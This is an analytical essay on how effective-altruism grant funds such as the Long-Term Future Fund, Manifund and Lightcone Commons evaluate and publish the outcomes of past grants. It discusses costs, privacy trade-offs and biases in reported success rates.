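He didn't say who did the evaluation, what it cost or what was wrong with it. "Unhappy with the results" could mean that the evaluation was poor or that its findings were unwelcome. Poor quality seems more likely, since he went on to talk about finding better solutions, but outsiders can't check. A fund that publishes only the evaluations it likes will tend to look better than it is. EA Funds could have avoided that suspicion by describing the problem in a few sentences, even without releasing the evaluation.

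Parikh sensibly planned to divide the grants into technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, general research on the long-term future, public communication, and several kinds of community building. This would have let him compare unsuccessful game developers with other communicators instead of with researchers. He also asked Nicolae for a list of the other disappointing grants, so that he could compare it with the grantees' internal progress reports. He thought that if there was a large mismatch, the fund should perhaps do more to explain why it considered the grants valuable. That response assumes the fund's opinion would usually be right, but a mismatch could also mean that the progress reports were too generous.

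No retrospective review of its grants seems to have appeared before the fund closed in August 2026. In later appeals to donors, the fund instead described applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, so that donors could see what more money would buy. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that most major funders wouldn't consider grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, and that many avoided controversial work, so nobody else was doing the fund's job at scale. That may well be a good reason to have such a fund, but it doesn't show whether this one chose its grants well.

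EA Funds' announcement of the closure doesn't include an assessment of past grants either. It would have been a natural occasion for a review, because the managers no longer had to worry about discouraging donors. A review could also have helped them decide how to distribute the remaining $2.8 million or so.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can examined the fund in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it to donors. Its write-up, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, covers six organisations that choose charities or make grants, two in each of three cause areas. Giving What We Can stopped one evaluation early because finishing it didn't seem worthwhile. The researchers had about ten working days for each organisation, including time for planning and correspondence.

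They began each evaluation with general questions and asked the organisation for information. They then picked the questions whose answers would change their decision, asked the organisation to comment on them, and investigated until they felt able to justify a recommendation. For the Animal Welfare Fund, for example, they asked whether its system for grading applications seemed to track how much good an extra dollar would do.

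They concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of use for more money. They knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. They therefore recommended the fund and gave it half the budget of their own new fund in that area. They also said that the Long-Term Future Fund needed to answer applicants faster and record more and better reasons for its grants, and attributed both problems mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with applications.

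This review largely assessed whether the fund was set up to make good decisions, whereas Sempere looked at what had happened after 23 of them. Reviewing process has advantages for a hits-based funder because an evaluator doesn't have to wait years for results, and bad luck can't make a sound decision look foolish. If a manager overlooks an obvious objection, an evaluator can see this in the notes whether or not the project later succeeds.

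The disadvantage is that nobody has shown how strongly good procedures predict good grants in this field. Townsend recognized this in the companion report on Longview Philanthropy's fund, writing that Longview's processes had less room for improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but that this didn't mean its grants were more cost-effective.

Townsend also used public information to check forecasts that Longview had made about one organisation when funding it several years earlier. The organisation had done at least as well as the forecasts implied. The check took little time because Longview had written down measurable expectations, although Longview told him that it now checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Giving What We Can found that the Long-Term Future Fund recorded little of its reasoning, which would have made the same check difficult and is one reason the fund's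 results are hard to evaluate.

The recommendation was a modest claim. The researchers had compared the fund with only one other in its area, and acknowledged limited information, conflicts of interest and little direct expertise. A donor who saw the fund recommended alongside GiveWell could easily have missed this. One reader wrote on the forum that Giving What We Can's messaging had led them to think the two were comparable. The fund's evaluator, who had since left Giving What We Can, replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview. A donor very worried about AI might reasonably choose a less thoroughly vetted fund over GiveWell.

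When Giving What We Can announced the results, it said there had previously been no independent evaluations of evaluators' work. It overlooked Sempere's review of the same fund, published two years earlier, as the critics of 2024 later did. Few people seem to have known that the review existed.

#### Later evaluations

Giving What We Can doesn't appear to have evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund again. It did re-evaluate Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme, which it had also examined in 2023. It didn't recommend the programme the first time, judging it slightly behind the Animal Welfare Fund, but a year later it recommended the programme and planned to give it half of Giving What We Can's animal fund (Whitfield, 2024, *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*). A second evaluation can change where money goes, and the Long-Term Future Fund would have been a good candidate for one because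 its staffing and funding bar changed considerably after 2023.

Instead, the 2023 recommendation guided donations for almost three years. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), donations to its own fund before October 2026 would still go to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund, both of which were closing. The researchers had wanted to do several new evaluations in this area during 2026, but of the eight grantmakers they approached, only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready.

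Paying for evaluators would therefore not have been enough, because the organisations they want to evaluate also need time and records. Giving What We Can won't apply its old verdict to the new Transformative AI Fund. It plans to hold back at least part of the donations it receives from October 2026 until it has finished a new set of evaluations in early 2027. The fund has agreed to take part in those evaluations.

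### What a better review would cost

One person in the 2024 discussion thought that a fund should probably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluating grants, though he doubted that funders would like the idea. Another reader proposed paying an outside evaluator $60,000, which is 2% of three years' grants from a fund that gives $1 million a year. The evaluator would work for four to six months, or 600 to 900 hours, at $67 to $100 an hour. With about 86 grants of $35,000 to review, the evaluator could spend seven to ten hours on each.

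The Long-Term Future Fund was much larger, but a percentage of its budget provides about the same amount of time per grant, because the budget grows with the number of grants. The table applies the same hourly rates to the 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million, from the year to March 2023.

| Proposal | Cost | Time per grant |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider searches for evidence that each project happened | $4,400 to $6,600 | 15 minutes |
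| Grantees fill in a form, and someone audits a tenth of them | $10,000 to $15,000 | 10 minutes to read each form, and 4 hours per audit |
| An outside evaluator, at 2% of the budget | $182,000 | 7 to 10 hours |
| Evaluation at 8% of the budget | $728,000 | 28 to 42 hours |

The first would resemble Sempere's review and have the same weakness. If about a quarter of the grantees again left too little evidence to judge their results, 69 of the 263 outcomes would be unknown. The proportion might be higher, because most of the later grants have only a one-line public description to compare with the results.

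Forms with random audits look like the best value. They would reach grantees who publish nothing, and they would cost less than half as much as one average grant, not counting the time needed to design the form and chase people who don't answer. The audits would catch few exaggerations directly. If 5% of grantees, or about 13 people, made serious false claims, auditing 26 forms would find one of them on average. The audits would mainly make grantees more careful, which requires telling them about the audits in advance.

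EA Funds had considered another approach in 2021. In the comments on Sempere's review, someone who was almost certainly its executive director suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received more than 120 points from the forum's voters. The payment wouldn't depend on the evaluation's conclusion, because he didn't want to pay people for saying what the fund wanted to hear. At the rates above, $2,000 would pay for 20 to 30 hours of work, or about an hour for each of the grants Sempere judged. Voters can tell whether an evaluation is interesting more easily than whether it is accurate, and a reviewer who wanted the money could improve their chances by choosing a controversial grant. He acknowledged that people could game the scheme.

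A review that costs 2% of the budget is worth it only if it makes the rest of the money about 2% more useful. For a fund making 263 grants a year, that is like replacing five grants that achieve nothing with five average ones. This depends on the managers learning something new from the review. One reader of the private version of Sempere's review, almost certainly Gooen, said that few of the results had really surprised him and that regular readers of the forum could probably have guessed most of them. Some of the fund's managers also read it and told Sempere that it was at least somewhat useful.

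If insiders already know roughly which grants went well, an expensive review of every grant would mainly benefit donors and other outsiders. The managers would learn more if the evaluator spent that time on grants whose outcome nobody knows, starting with grantees who were never heard from again. Sempere's sample included six such grants, worth $287,900 in total. Spending ten hours on each of the six would have cost at most $6,000 altogether.

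## Why evaluations of failed grants are rarely published

A fund that found out which of its grants had failed would still have to decide how much to publish. Large foundations usually publish very little about their failures. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a non-profit that studies grantmakers, looked at 73 foundation websites and found that 5% had lessons from projects that hadn't succeeded (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, *Sharing What Matters*, 2016). It also surveyed the chief executives of 145 American foundations that give at least $5 million a year, and fewer than a third thought their foundation was very open about what hadn't worked.

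| Limit on the foundation's openness | Share of chief executives |
|---|---|
| Staff lack the time | 31% |
| Some staff are more open than others | 28% |
| The board is cautious | 25% |
| Others could misrepresent or misunderstand the work | 22% |
| Revealing information could put grantees at risk | 22% |
| News of a failure could cost grantees other funding | 19% |
| Nothing | 24% |

Small funds give some of the same reasons. Most of these reasons are better arguments against naming the grantees who failed than against publishing how many failed.

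### Harm to grantees

In *Measure is unceasing* (2021), Sempere listed five options for his review of the Long-Term Future Fund, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the summary. He chose to publish the summary and two evaluations, because this seemed least risky. The evaluations were of Robert Miles, a fairly public figure, and Vyacheslav Matyuhin, whose permission he asked.

He thought that researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and that a public verdict could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them poorly. Most of them had probably taken a reasonable risk that didn't work out. His evaluations were fairly speculative, and a mistaken one might do disproportionate harm to the person it was about.

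Sempere could have made mistakes, since some of the work he couldn't find at first turned out to exist. He asked for views in a forum thread, *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* (2021). One commenter described a grant to write a book that never appears. The author may have failed to write anything good, or may have had cancer. After a quick search, the commenter would report only that it was unclear what had happened. Another commenter, probably Sempere, replied that silence is still evidence of failure, because most failed projects end quietly while many successful ones get a write-up.

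Both can be right. Suppose that 60 of 100 grants succeed, and that a reviewer can find something from 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. The reviewer finds nothing for 44 grants, of which 32 failed. Finding nothing therefore raises the probability of failure from 40% to 73%, but a reviewer who published all 44 as failures would be wrong about 12 of them. At the same rates, one or two of the six grants on which Sempere found very little would have been successes.

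The first commenter was therefore more willing to judge a whole round of grants than a single grant. If seven of ten grants had no visible results, the commenter would think less of the fund's average grant without calling any particular grantee a failure. The commenter would also be blunter about large organisations, such as one that had received $1 million to share its work and whose website had vanished three years later.

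Another commenter pointed out that a frank evaluation of a named grantee does less harm when it is one of 20 than when it is published alone and looks like an attack. The post about Lone Pine Games singled out one grantee but left the "many even worse" cases unnamed. That protected those people, but readers couldn't check whether their grants were worse.

The harshest replies in *Review of past grants* were about the fund and the effective altruism movement. One reader said the project "reads like a joke" and would put off newcomers, and another saw the defence of the grant as a sign of rot in the movement. This is a single case involving a company, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to a named researcher. There seems to be no data on how published evaluations affect grantees' careers, partly because funders publish so few.

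### Grantees who want privacy

Some grantees don't want anyone to know they received a grant, whether or not it succeeds. In November 2021, EA Funds told applicants that they could decline to have a public report. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) said that declining would very rarely affect the chances of funding for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly reduce them for established organisations.

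A commenter, almost certainly Bergal, explained that several people had told EA Funds they weren't applying because of the reports. Some people might worry about future jobs or be asking for money for mental health support. Bergal wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to be a good default source of money for individuals, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

This is direct evidence that publicity discourages some applicants. Those reports mostly explained why the fund liked a project, so publicly judging the results would presumably discourage more people. But only 65 of the 468 grantees (14%) in the fund's last two payout reports asked to be left out. The fund could respect those requests and still publish something about the other 86%.

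Donors objected to the new policy. One doubted that mental health grants were a good way to improve the long-term future, and wanted at least to know how much the fund spent on them. The donor suggested publishing totals for each type of private grant, such as $100,000 a quarter for individuals' mental health. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to it, but wanted them to be able to refuse to be included even in the totals.

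Another donor shared this concern and later asked for an update. Parikh, who had just taken over, replied that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that ordinary donors weren't paying for work they couldn't see. That doesn't seem to have always happened, since one reader came to the thread after finding a large undisclosed grant in an Animal Welfare Fund report. After FTX collapsed, readers raised the issue again and asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered.

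### Candour

The Animal Welfare Fund has explained most clearly why a small fund might keep failures private. When a reader asked for annual reports on its grants' results, a manager replied that publishing individual outcomes, particularly unsuccessful ones, could make grantees less frank with the fund and lead readers to draw overly broad conclusions about a type of work or a grantee's abilities. The manager preferred to publish overall success rates or highlight the few grants that accounted for most of the impact.

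Grantees who hope for a renewal already have a reason to make their results sound better, even if only the fund reads them. Publication would probably do more to change what grantees report if they don't plan to apply again. They have little to lose by telling the fund privately that a project failed, but a future employer could read a public admission. A fund that learns about outcomes mainly from renewal applications knows least about these grantees, so it should be especially careful not to discourage them from being honest.

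The World Bank has had a related problem with staff who assess their own projects. In *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*, the bank's Independent Evaluation Group wrote that good self-evaluation was discouraged by incentives, including the group's own way of rating and validating the assessments. Staff tended to treat the task as compliance. *Self-Evaluation and Learning*, also by the group, argued that teams needed safe spaces "shielded from public scrutiny". This supports the Animal Welfare Fund's argument to some extent, but the group also thought managers made too little use of the assessments, and keeping them private wouldn't fix that.

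The worry that readers will draw overly broad conclusions is also reasonable. Some readers of *Review of past grants* quickly drew conclusions about a whole movement from one missing video game. They might have been slower to do so if the fund had published the results of its other grants, which would have shown how typical the game was. Publishing only the successes would encourage overly favorable conclusions instead.

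### Staff time

The Animal Welfare Fund's other reason was its limited staff time, and larger funders have the same complaint. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed 119 foundation chief executives in 2017 and interviewed 41. *Understanding & Sharing What Works* (Buteau and Glickman, 2018) reports that more than half said foundations didn't share more of what they learned because they lacked time, expertise or money. One of them said, "We're so busy looking forward and less concerned about looking back."

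How convincing this is depends on what the fund would publish. If 40% of the 263 grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in the year to March 2023 produced little, there would be about 105 to write up. Writing a fair paragraph about each, sending it to the grantee and dealing with the reply might take two hours per grant, or 210 hours in total, which is about 9% of the managers' estimated time. Counting how many grants had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed would take perhaps a day, if somebody had already judged each one.

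The Animal Welfare Fund tracked impact internally, so it may have had most of what it needed for such a count. The Long-Term Future Fund had progress reports but apparently had not systematically judged how its grants turned out. Lack of time explains why that fund published neither individual failures nor totals.

### The funder's own interest

A fund that depends on donations has an obvious reason not to publicize its failures. No manager of the Long-Term Future Fund or the Animal Welfare Fund seems to have said publicly that this affected what they published, so any such effect is only an inference from the funds' incentives.

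The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018), citing Buteau and Glickman's work, reports that 37% of chief executives at larger foundations mentioned reluctance to reveal mistakes or failures, and 34% mentioned pressure from their boards to withhold them. The percentages may come from the 41 interviews, in which case they represent 15 and 14 people.

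One of those quoted led a community foundation, which raises money from local donors. "People give us money because they trust us," this leader said, adding that foundations don't want to tell many people when they are getting things wrong. Community foundations depend on donations, much as the Long-Term Future Fund did, while independent foundations usually have an endowment. In the survey, Buteau and Glickman found that community foundations published less about what wasn't working than independent ones did. Foundations that gave away less money also published less. Fear of losing donors could explain why community foundations published less, but they were also more likely to say they invested too little in learning what worked, so they may have had less to publish.

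The evidence about the Long-Term Future Fund is mixed. In the announcement of the fund's closure, published by EA Funds, Parikh wrote that some of the grants he was most excited about had created reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the wider movement, so he had to consider reputation when making grants. But the managers could be very frank when asked about a bad grant. The primary evaluator of the Lone Pine Games grant called it bad in retrospect, and told donors who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's not to give to the fund. Another manager said that, in their own grantmaking, they didn't take bad publicity into account in the way one reader had proposed.

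Concern for grantees can't explain why the fund never published an overall failure rate, because nobody could be identified from a total for hundreds of grants. The main remaining explanations are lack of time and self-interest. Lack of time seems more likely, given how openly the managers criticised their own decisions, though they might do that in reply to a critic and still not volunteer a list of failures.

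It is also unclear whether admitting failures would cost a fund much money. *Does voluntary disclosure matter when organizations violate stakeholder trust?* describes an experiment in which a non-profit's disclosure of its own scandal didn't effectively reduce the damage to people's willingness to donate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* (2019) reports a more encouraging result, a link between transparency and higher donations. That study used more than 14,000 charity profiles from GuideStar, which rates charities on how much information they provide. But charities that raise more money may also have more staff to fill in a profile.

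Neither study is about a grantmaker reporting failed grants. Failed grants are less shameful than a scandal, and a hits-based funder expects them. EA Funds tells potential donors to the Transformative AI Fund that most of the fund's grants will return little or nothing. Donors who give knowing this shouldn't be shocked by a list of failures, and might be more suspicious if the fund reported none.

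### Why small funds have a harder problem

A large foundation can describe a failed programme involving 30 organisations without harming any of them much. But many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees were individuals, and the fund had already published their names, grant sizes and plans. Someone who reads that a $40,000 project on a certain topic failed can often find the grantee in the public database within a minute.

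Removing a grantee's name does little to hide their identity when the work is unusual. In their report on grants from late 2021, Bergal and colleagues listed $27,000 for a study of which island societies would likely survive a catastrophe that blocked out the sun. The researchers finished the study, but if they hadn't, readers of an evaluation that left out their names could still have identified them from the topic. The same report anonymously lists $90,000 for six months of AI alignment research. That description could fit many people, which protects the grantee but also prevents outsiders from finding out what the grant produced.

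Totals can also identify grantees if the groups are small. If a fund reports that both of its video game grants in a certain year failed, readers can tell which two it means. A small fund may have to combine several years or several kinds of work before it can publish a failure rate without identifying anyone, which makes the rate less useful.

A failed grant also tends to matter more to an individual than to an organisation. An organisation with ten projects can point to the other nine, while an independent researcher may have spent a whole year on the one that failed. In a small field, the people who read the evaluation will include many of that researcher's possible employers and funders.

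### Safer ways to publish failures

Publishing totals, as the Animal Welfare Fund preferred, protects grantees well and takes little time, but outsiders can't check the totals. The fund decides what counts as a success and how to treat unknown results, and such choices moved the success rate in Sempere's review from 33% to 81%. The fund could reduce this problem by publishing its definitions and the number of unknown results, and by letting someone independent check a sample in private. In a discussion of EA Funds' private grants, one commenter suggested a jury of randomly selected donors who would sign confidentiality agreements and vote on whether each grant had been reasonable. The fund would have to publish the votes. A jury could check outcomes in the same way, though this would take the donors' time and wouldn't explain particular failures to other readers.

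A fund that publishes write-ups of all its successes can cast suspicion on the grantees it leaves out. Sempere considered publishing all his positive evaluations together with the summary. Readers could then have compared them with the public list of 28 grants and found the 17 that were missing. Only six of those had done worse than expected, but all 17 grantees would have come under suspicion, including the 11 whose grants he hadn't evaluated or had found too little information about. Highlighting only some of the successes avoids this, but readers learn little about how common success is.

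The fund could instead ask for consent in the grant agreement. If it waits until the results are in, grantees whose projects failed will refuse more often. Suppose that 60 of 100 grants succeed, and that 90% of the successful grantees but only half of the others agree to publication. The published success rate would be 73% instead of 60%. Asking early should reduce this bias, because applicants don't yet know how their projects will turn out. But it will also deter some people from applying, as EA Funds had already found with payout reports.

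It would also prevent delays later. When readers asked about the terms of the Lone Pine Games grant, Parikh was uncomfortable saying more until he had asked the grantee. One person in Sempere's thread suggested letting grantees veto publication of their evaluation. The reviewer would then say only whether the evaluation was positive or negative, without naming the grantee or describing the work. Readers would still get a complete count of positive and negative evaluations, but they wouldn't learn what went wrong.

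Reviewing organisations before individuals would reduce the harm to people. Sempere thought it was generally acceptable to evaluate public figures and organisations. A commenter agreed about any organisation that asks the public for money, but was less sure about those that get their money from a fund like the Long-Term Future Fund. Very small organisations are also hard to distinguish from individuals. For example, the evaluator of the Lone Pine Games grant referred to "the creator", so the company may have been little more than one person. Reviewing only organisations would also miss most of the work of a fund that gives most of its grants to individuals. It might make the fund look worse than it was, too, since individuals did better than organisations in Sempere's sample.

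Giving grantees a right of reply can prevent some mistakes. The Long-Term Future Fund already showed payout reports to grantees before publishing them, so it could have done the same with evaluations. Sempere worried about how much time this would add. Commenters suggested stating a publication date in the first email, saying how much discussion the reviewer has time for, and summarising objections instead of printing them in full. One commenter also warned that details that seem trivial to a reviewer, such as someone's real name or what an organisation pays its staff, may matter a great deal to those involved. A right of reply works less well when the reviewer is also the funder, because a grantee who hopes for more money may be reluctant to argue.

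Finally, a fund could wait a few years. By then the grantee may have a steady job and other work to show, and slow projects have had time to produce results, so the reviewer is less likely to mistake a slow success for a failure. But the evaluation may come too late to help donors. Sempere's review appeared about two years after the grants it covered, and commenters thought the fund had already changed too much for the results to apply to it. A late review of the Long-Term Future Fund could still be useful, because some of its former managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

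## How regrantors and paid evaluators are judged on past grants

Manifund can respond to poor grantmaking by giving the regrantor less money next time. In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund said that with $2 million it could start 10 to 15 regrantors with about $100,000 each and give more to those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it might give 15 "proven" regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. This fourfold difference would give regrantors a good reason to choose grants well, provided Manifund can tell who has done so.

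Manifund can't base top-ups during the year much on results, because most of the projects will still be running. It will mostly give them to regrantors whose grants look promising to its staff. Results can affect a regrantor's budget a year or two later, if someone has checked them by then. Past grants will also matter less for some of the new regrantors. Manifund wants employees of AI companies, many of whom now have money to give away, to pay for part of their own regranting budgets, and nobody else can cut that part if the grants go badly.

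### What Manifund's public record contains

By mid-2026, Manifund's data page listed 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The page gives dates, amounts and many of the regrantors' reasons, but has no column for results, so readers have to investigate each project separately to find out how the grants turned out.

At least some grantees write final reports. The philosopher Robert Long received $7,200 in 2023 for research on AI consciousness, and Manifund quotes his final report, in which he called the grant "absolutely clutch". Manifund doesn't appear to have published how many grantees file one, or whether failing to do so affects their chances of getting more money.

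Following up on every grant would make little sense. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million, and roughly half were for $5,000 or less. At $67 to $100 an hour, four hours of checking would cost $270 to $400, more than half of a $500 travel grant. But the ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 42% of the money, and one person could spend four hours on each of those in a working week.

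### Repeat grants

A regrantor has the best reason to look at earlier results when the same project wants more money. Regrantors paid the same project more than once in 11 cases during the 2025–26 cycle. In seven, all the payments came in the same month, so the later ones were more like additions to the first grant than renewals. In two others, the payments were a month apart. Only two projects had enough time between payments to produce much: AI Digest, and a project on how AI systems might interact with agents they can't communicate with.

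AI Digest makes interactive explanations and demonstrations of what AI can do. The regrantor Joel Becker gave it $20,000 in July 2025, $20,000 in two grants in October, and $32,000 in December. Three other regrantors had given it $25,000 in June, and all three cited its earlier work. Neel Nanda praised two of its explainers, and Thomas Larsen wrote that there was a good chance he would give more later. The Manifund data page has only one comment from Becker for his four payments. It opens with why he values testing AI systems in realistic conditions, and the page doesn't include what he learned between July and December.

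Becker's comment on Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety group in Sydney, comes closer to a public follow-up. He gave the group grants of $50,000 and $100,000 in April 2026. He wrote that his original comment on Sean, who appears to lead the group, "continues to stand up well", and said that colleagues had heavily influenced his updated view. Readers can compare his two assessments of Sean. But the newer comment begins with Sean's competence rather than anything the group had produced, and much of the evidence came from people who know Sean. The original comment may have accompanied a grant under another project title, which a count of repeat grants by project would miss.

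Some regrantors know what a group has achieved because they use its work. In February 2026 the safety researcher Ethan Perez gave $100,000 to Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. He wrote that its research had been among the biggest influences on his own and had raised several areas he and his collaborators hadn't considered. This is good evidence, and collecting it took none of the time he set aside for grantmaking. But regrantors only have such evidence about work they would have read anyway, so Manifund can't use it to judge a grant for a documentary or a career change.

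### The 2025 review of six regrants

In 2025, Jesse Richardson, who had just joined Manifund's staff, discussed three grants that had gone well and three that might not have suited regranting in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. Richardson called the opinions low-confidence.

| Project | Amount from regrantors | Regrantors | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, research on how neural networks develop during training | $143,200 | Four, mainly Evan Hubinger | Good |
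| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology | $37,000 | Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger | Good |
| A 2024 survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd | Good |
| Epoch AI, a pilot for an AI benchmark | $200,000 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Poor fit |
| AI Safety & Society, a platform for articles about AI | $250,000 | Dan Hendrycks | Poor fit |
| SaferAI, general support | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | Poor fit |

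The regrantors funded Timaeus to find out whether its new approach to understanding neural networks was worth pursuing. Hubinger had mentored Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland and knew things about the team that other funders didn't. Richardson, who wasn't well placed to judge the research directly, thought the approach had proved worth pursuing, citing the papers that followed and talks at three leading AI companies. Hoogland said the money let the team start months earlier and that the public grant helped persuade later funders.

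The assessment of the survey came closest to comparing a plan with its results. Gavin Leech published the survey in December 2024, and Richardson found it about as comprehensive as the previous year's edition, though it got roughly half as many votes on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy chose not to fund a polished version for policymakers, so that version never appeared. Richardson would still have supported the survey knowing the outcome, but Nanda, who had paid for part of the work, was less optimistic that it had been a particularly good grant.

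ChinaTalk was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year before it received its first regrant, of $37,000. Its audience then grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. That growth is easy to check, but it is harder to tell how much of it the regrant caused. The regrant probably made a difference, since it was larger than ChinaTalk's annual budget.

#### What "poor fit" meant

Richardson's criticisms of the other three grants had little to do with results. Epoch AI had given few details of its benchmark because the project was confidential, and Richardson worried that it might help companies build more capable AI. Hendrycks had given the $250,000 to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson was also concerned that SaferAI's inexperienced leaders were trying to grow it too fast. Gleave still supported that grant, because SaferAI was one of very few policy groups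 to have made progress in the European Union and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

Two of the projects were too new to judge. SaferAI had received its grant only in February 2025, and AI Safety & Society had launched two weeks before the review, under the name AI Frontiers. Hendrycks objected to including AI Frontiers for this reason. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his earlier grant for a benchmark called WMDP, which was similar but had had more time to produce results.

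Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, added that the review wasn't calling the three grants bad. Manifund wanted its regrantors to find people and projects that other funders had undervalued, and these organisations already had money and good reputations. That test doesn't measure results, since a grant can fail it and still do a lot of good, and a project that no other funder would support passes it easily even if it never produces anything.

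Chen noticed that the poor fits tended to be grants of $100,000 or more to established, well-funded organisations, each made by a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor. This makes sense for someone short of time, who can give $250,000 in an afternoon to a group they already know but might need weeks to find ten small projects. Chen didn't want to turn the pattern into a rule, though, since most regrants come from one person each and busy people are often busy because they are good at what they do.

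Later results support his caution. In 2026, as he had suggested a year earlier, Manifund listed Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for WMDP among its successes. The money paid for consultants to help write roughly 3,600 questions that test an AI model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, and WMDP became a standard benchmark for research on making models forget such knowledge. The list also includes $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming and already had $2 million from other funders. Chen's pattern may help identify grants where Manifund's money made less difference, but it isn't a good way to find failures.

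#### Why six cases give no success rate

Richardson chose the six grants as illustrations, three of them good examples and three poor fits. The even split and the poor fits' 74% share of the $739,200 therefore reflect only that choice. The six were among the 185 grants that Manifund's regrantors had made by the time its 2025 cycle began. None of the six projects had taken the money and disappeared, so the review doesn't show how often that happened or which regrantors it happened to.

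In 2026, a Manifund staff member asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent, to review Manifund's regrants and rank the best ones in retrospect. Six of the agent's top eight went into the list of successes. This method can search hundreds of grants with little effort, though it will tend to favour projects that leave a lot of evidence online. Manifund could also use it to find the projects that left none, then email those grantees to ask what happened.

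### When later funding counts as success

Manifund makes its boldest claim about Timaeus, which later merged with an organisation called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant at that point. Manifund estimated that if the $143,000 it gave Timaeus had been a stake in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

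The later grant is good evidence that the regrantors were early to spot a team that a large, well-staffed funder came to value, but weaker evidence that the money did $7.6 million worth of good. Coefficient Giving was paying for what it expected the merged group to achieve, and it might be wrong.

The comparison with a start-up also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. An investor keeps the profit even if someone else would have bought the same shares, but a donor should count only the difference the money made. For the Timaeus grant alone to justify all $5.2 million, Manifund would need to deserve credit for at least 68% of the $7.6 million. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other early funding anyway, so the regrant may mainly have let the team start a few months sooner. Those months could have been very valuable, but 68% seems too high.

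Later funding isn't a fully independent check on a regrantor's judgment either. Hoogland said other funders could see who was backing the team and why, and thought this played a significant part in winning more money. If a respected regrantor's public comment persuades others to give, those grants partly reflect trust in the regrantor.

### Joel Becker's record

Becker may be the best example of a regrantor whose budget grew after good early grants. He made eight grants worth about $51,000 in the second half of 2023. Two of them, to ChinaTalk and to Robert Long, are on Manifund's list of successes. A year after his grant, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. In the 2025–26 cycle, Becker made 11 grants worth about $351,000, nearly seven times as much.

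This is how Manifund's system is supposed to work, but the results of Becker's early grants may not explain the increase. He also joined METR in 2025 and coauthored some of its most discussed work, so Manifund had other grounds for trusting him with more money.

Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to help him do well, but he concluded that it had mattered little in his 2023 grants. Only one of the eight came from asking people for recommendations, and one other from something he already knew privately. He still felt good about his decisions, citing mostly that other regrantors had agreed with his reasoning and that most of the projects had since attracted significant money from elsewhere. Both kinds of evidence are about what other funders thought, though he could hardly have known much more so soon after making the grants.

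He also found that making grants in public, with his name on them, made him question his reasoning more than he had when giving to charity privately. He felt responsible for whether projects happened and didn't want to look foolish in front of professional peers. Manifund benefits from this extra questioning before any results arrive, and even if nobody ever checks them.

When Becker considered expanding regranting, he worried less about part-time work than about each regrantor running out of good opportunities. An independent regrantor hears about relatively few projects and funds the best ones first, so their early results look unusually good. A platform that sets budgets by past results can therefore overestimate what a regrantor would achieve with more money. Suppose a regrantor's first $50,000 does good worth five times its cost, and the next $150,000 would do good worth twice its cost.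 If Manifund raises the budget to $200,000 because of the early results, the average falls to 2.75 times. Manifund might do better to give some of the extra money to three new regrantors, if it can find three good ones.

Becker's lack of concern about part-time work is better evidence about choosing grants than about following up on them. He did a lot of choosing and enjoyed it, although it took a good deal of time. An active regrantor with eight grants can keep up with most of them through ordinary contact, while the Long-Term Future Fund's nine managers had 263 grants to follow in one year.

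### Paying evaluators at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, pays evaluators 2% of the money directed through them and takes another 3% for the platform (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders keep control of their money and decide which evaluators to follow, if any. Each evaluator ranks applications in the order they would fund them, and when several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. The first evaluators included Habryka, Parikh, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing, planned to put about $2 million into the first round.

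Evaluating for Lightcone Commons is a part-time job. Habryka told evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work when they start and another 20 to 30 hours in each three-month round, which adds up to 120 to 170 hours in the first year. He expected many people to exceed that minimum. A Long-Term Future Fund manager who worked three to ten hours a week would have put in 150 to 500 hours in a year.

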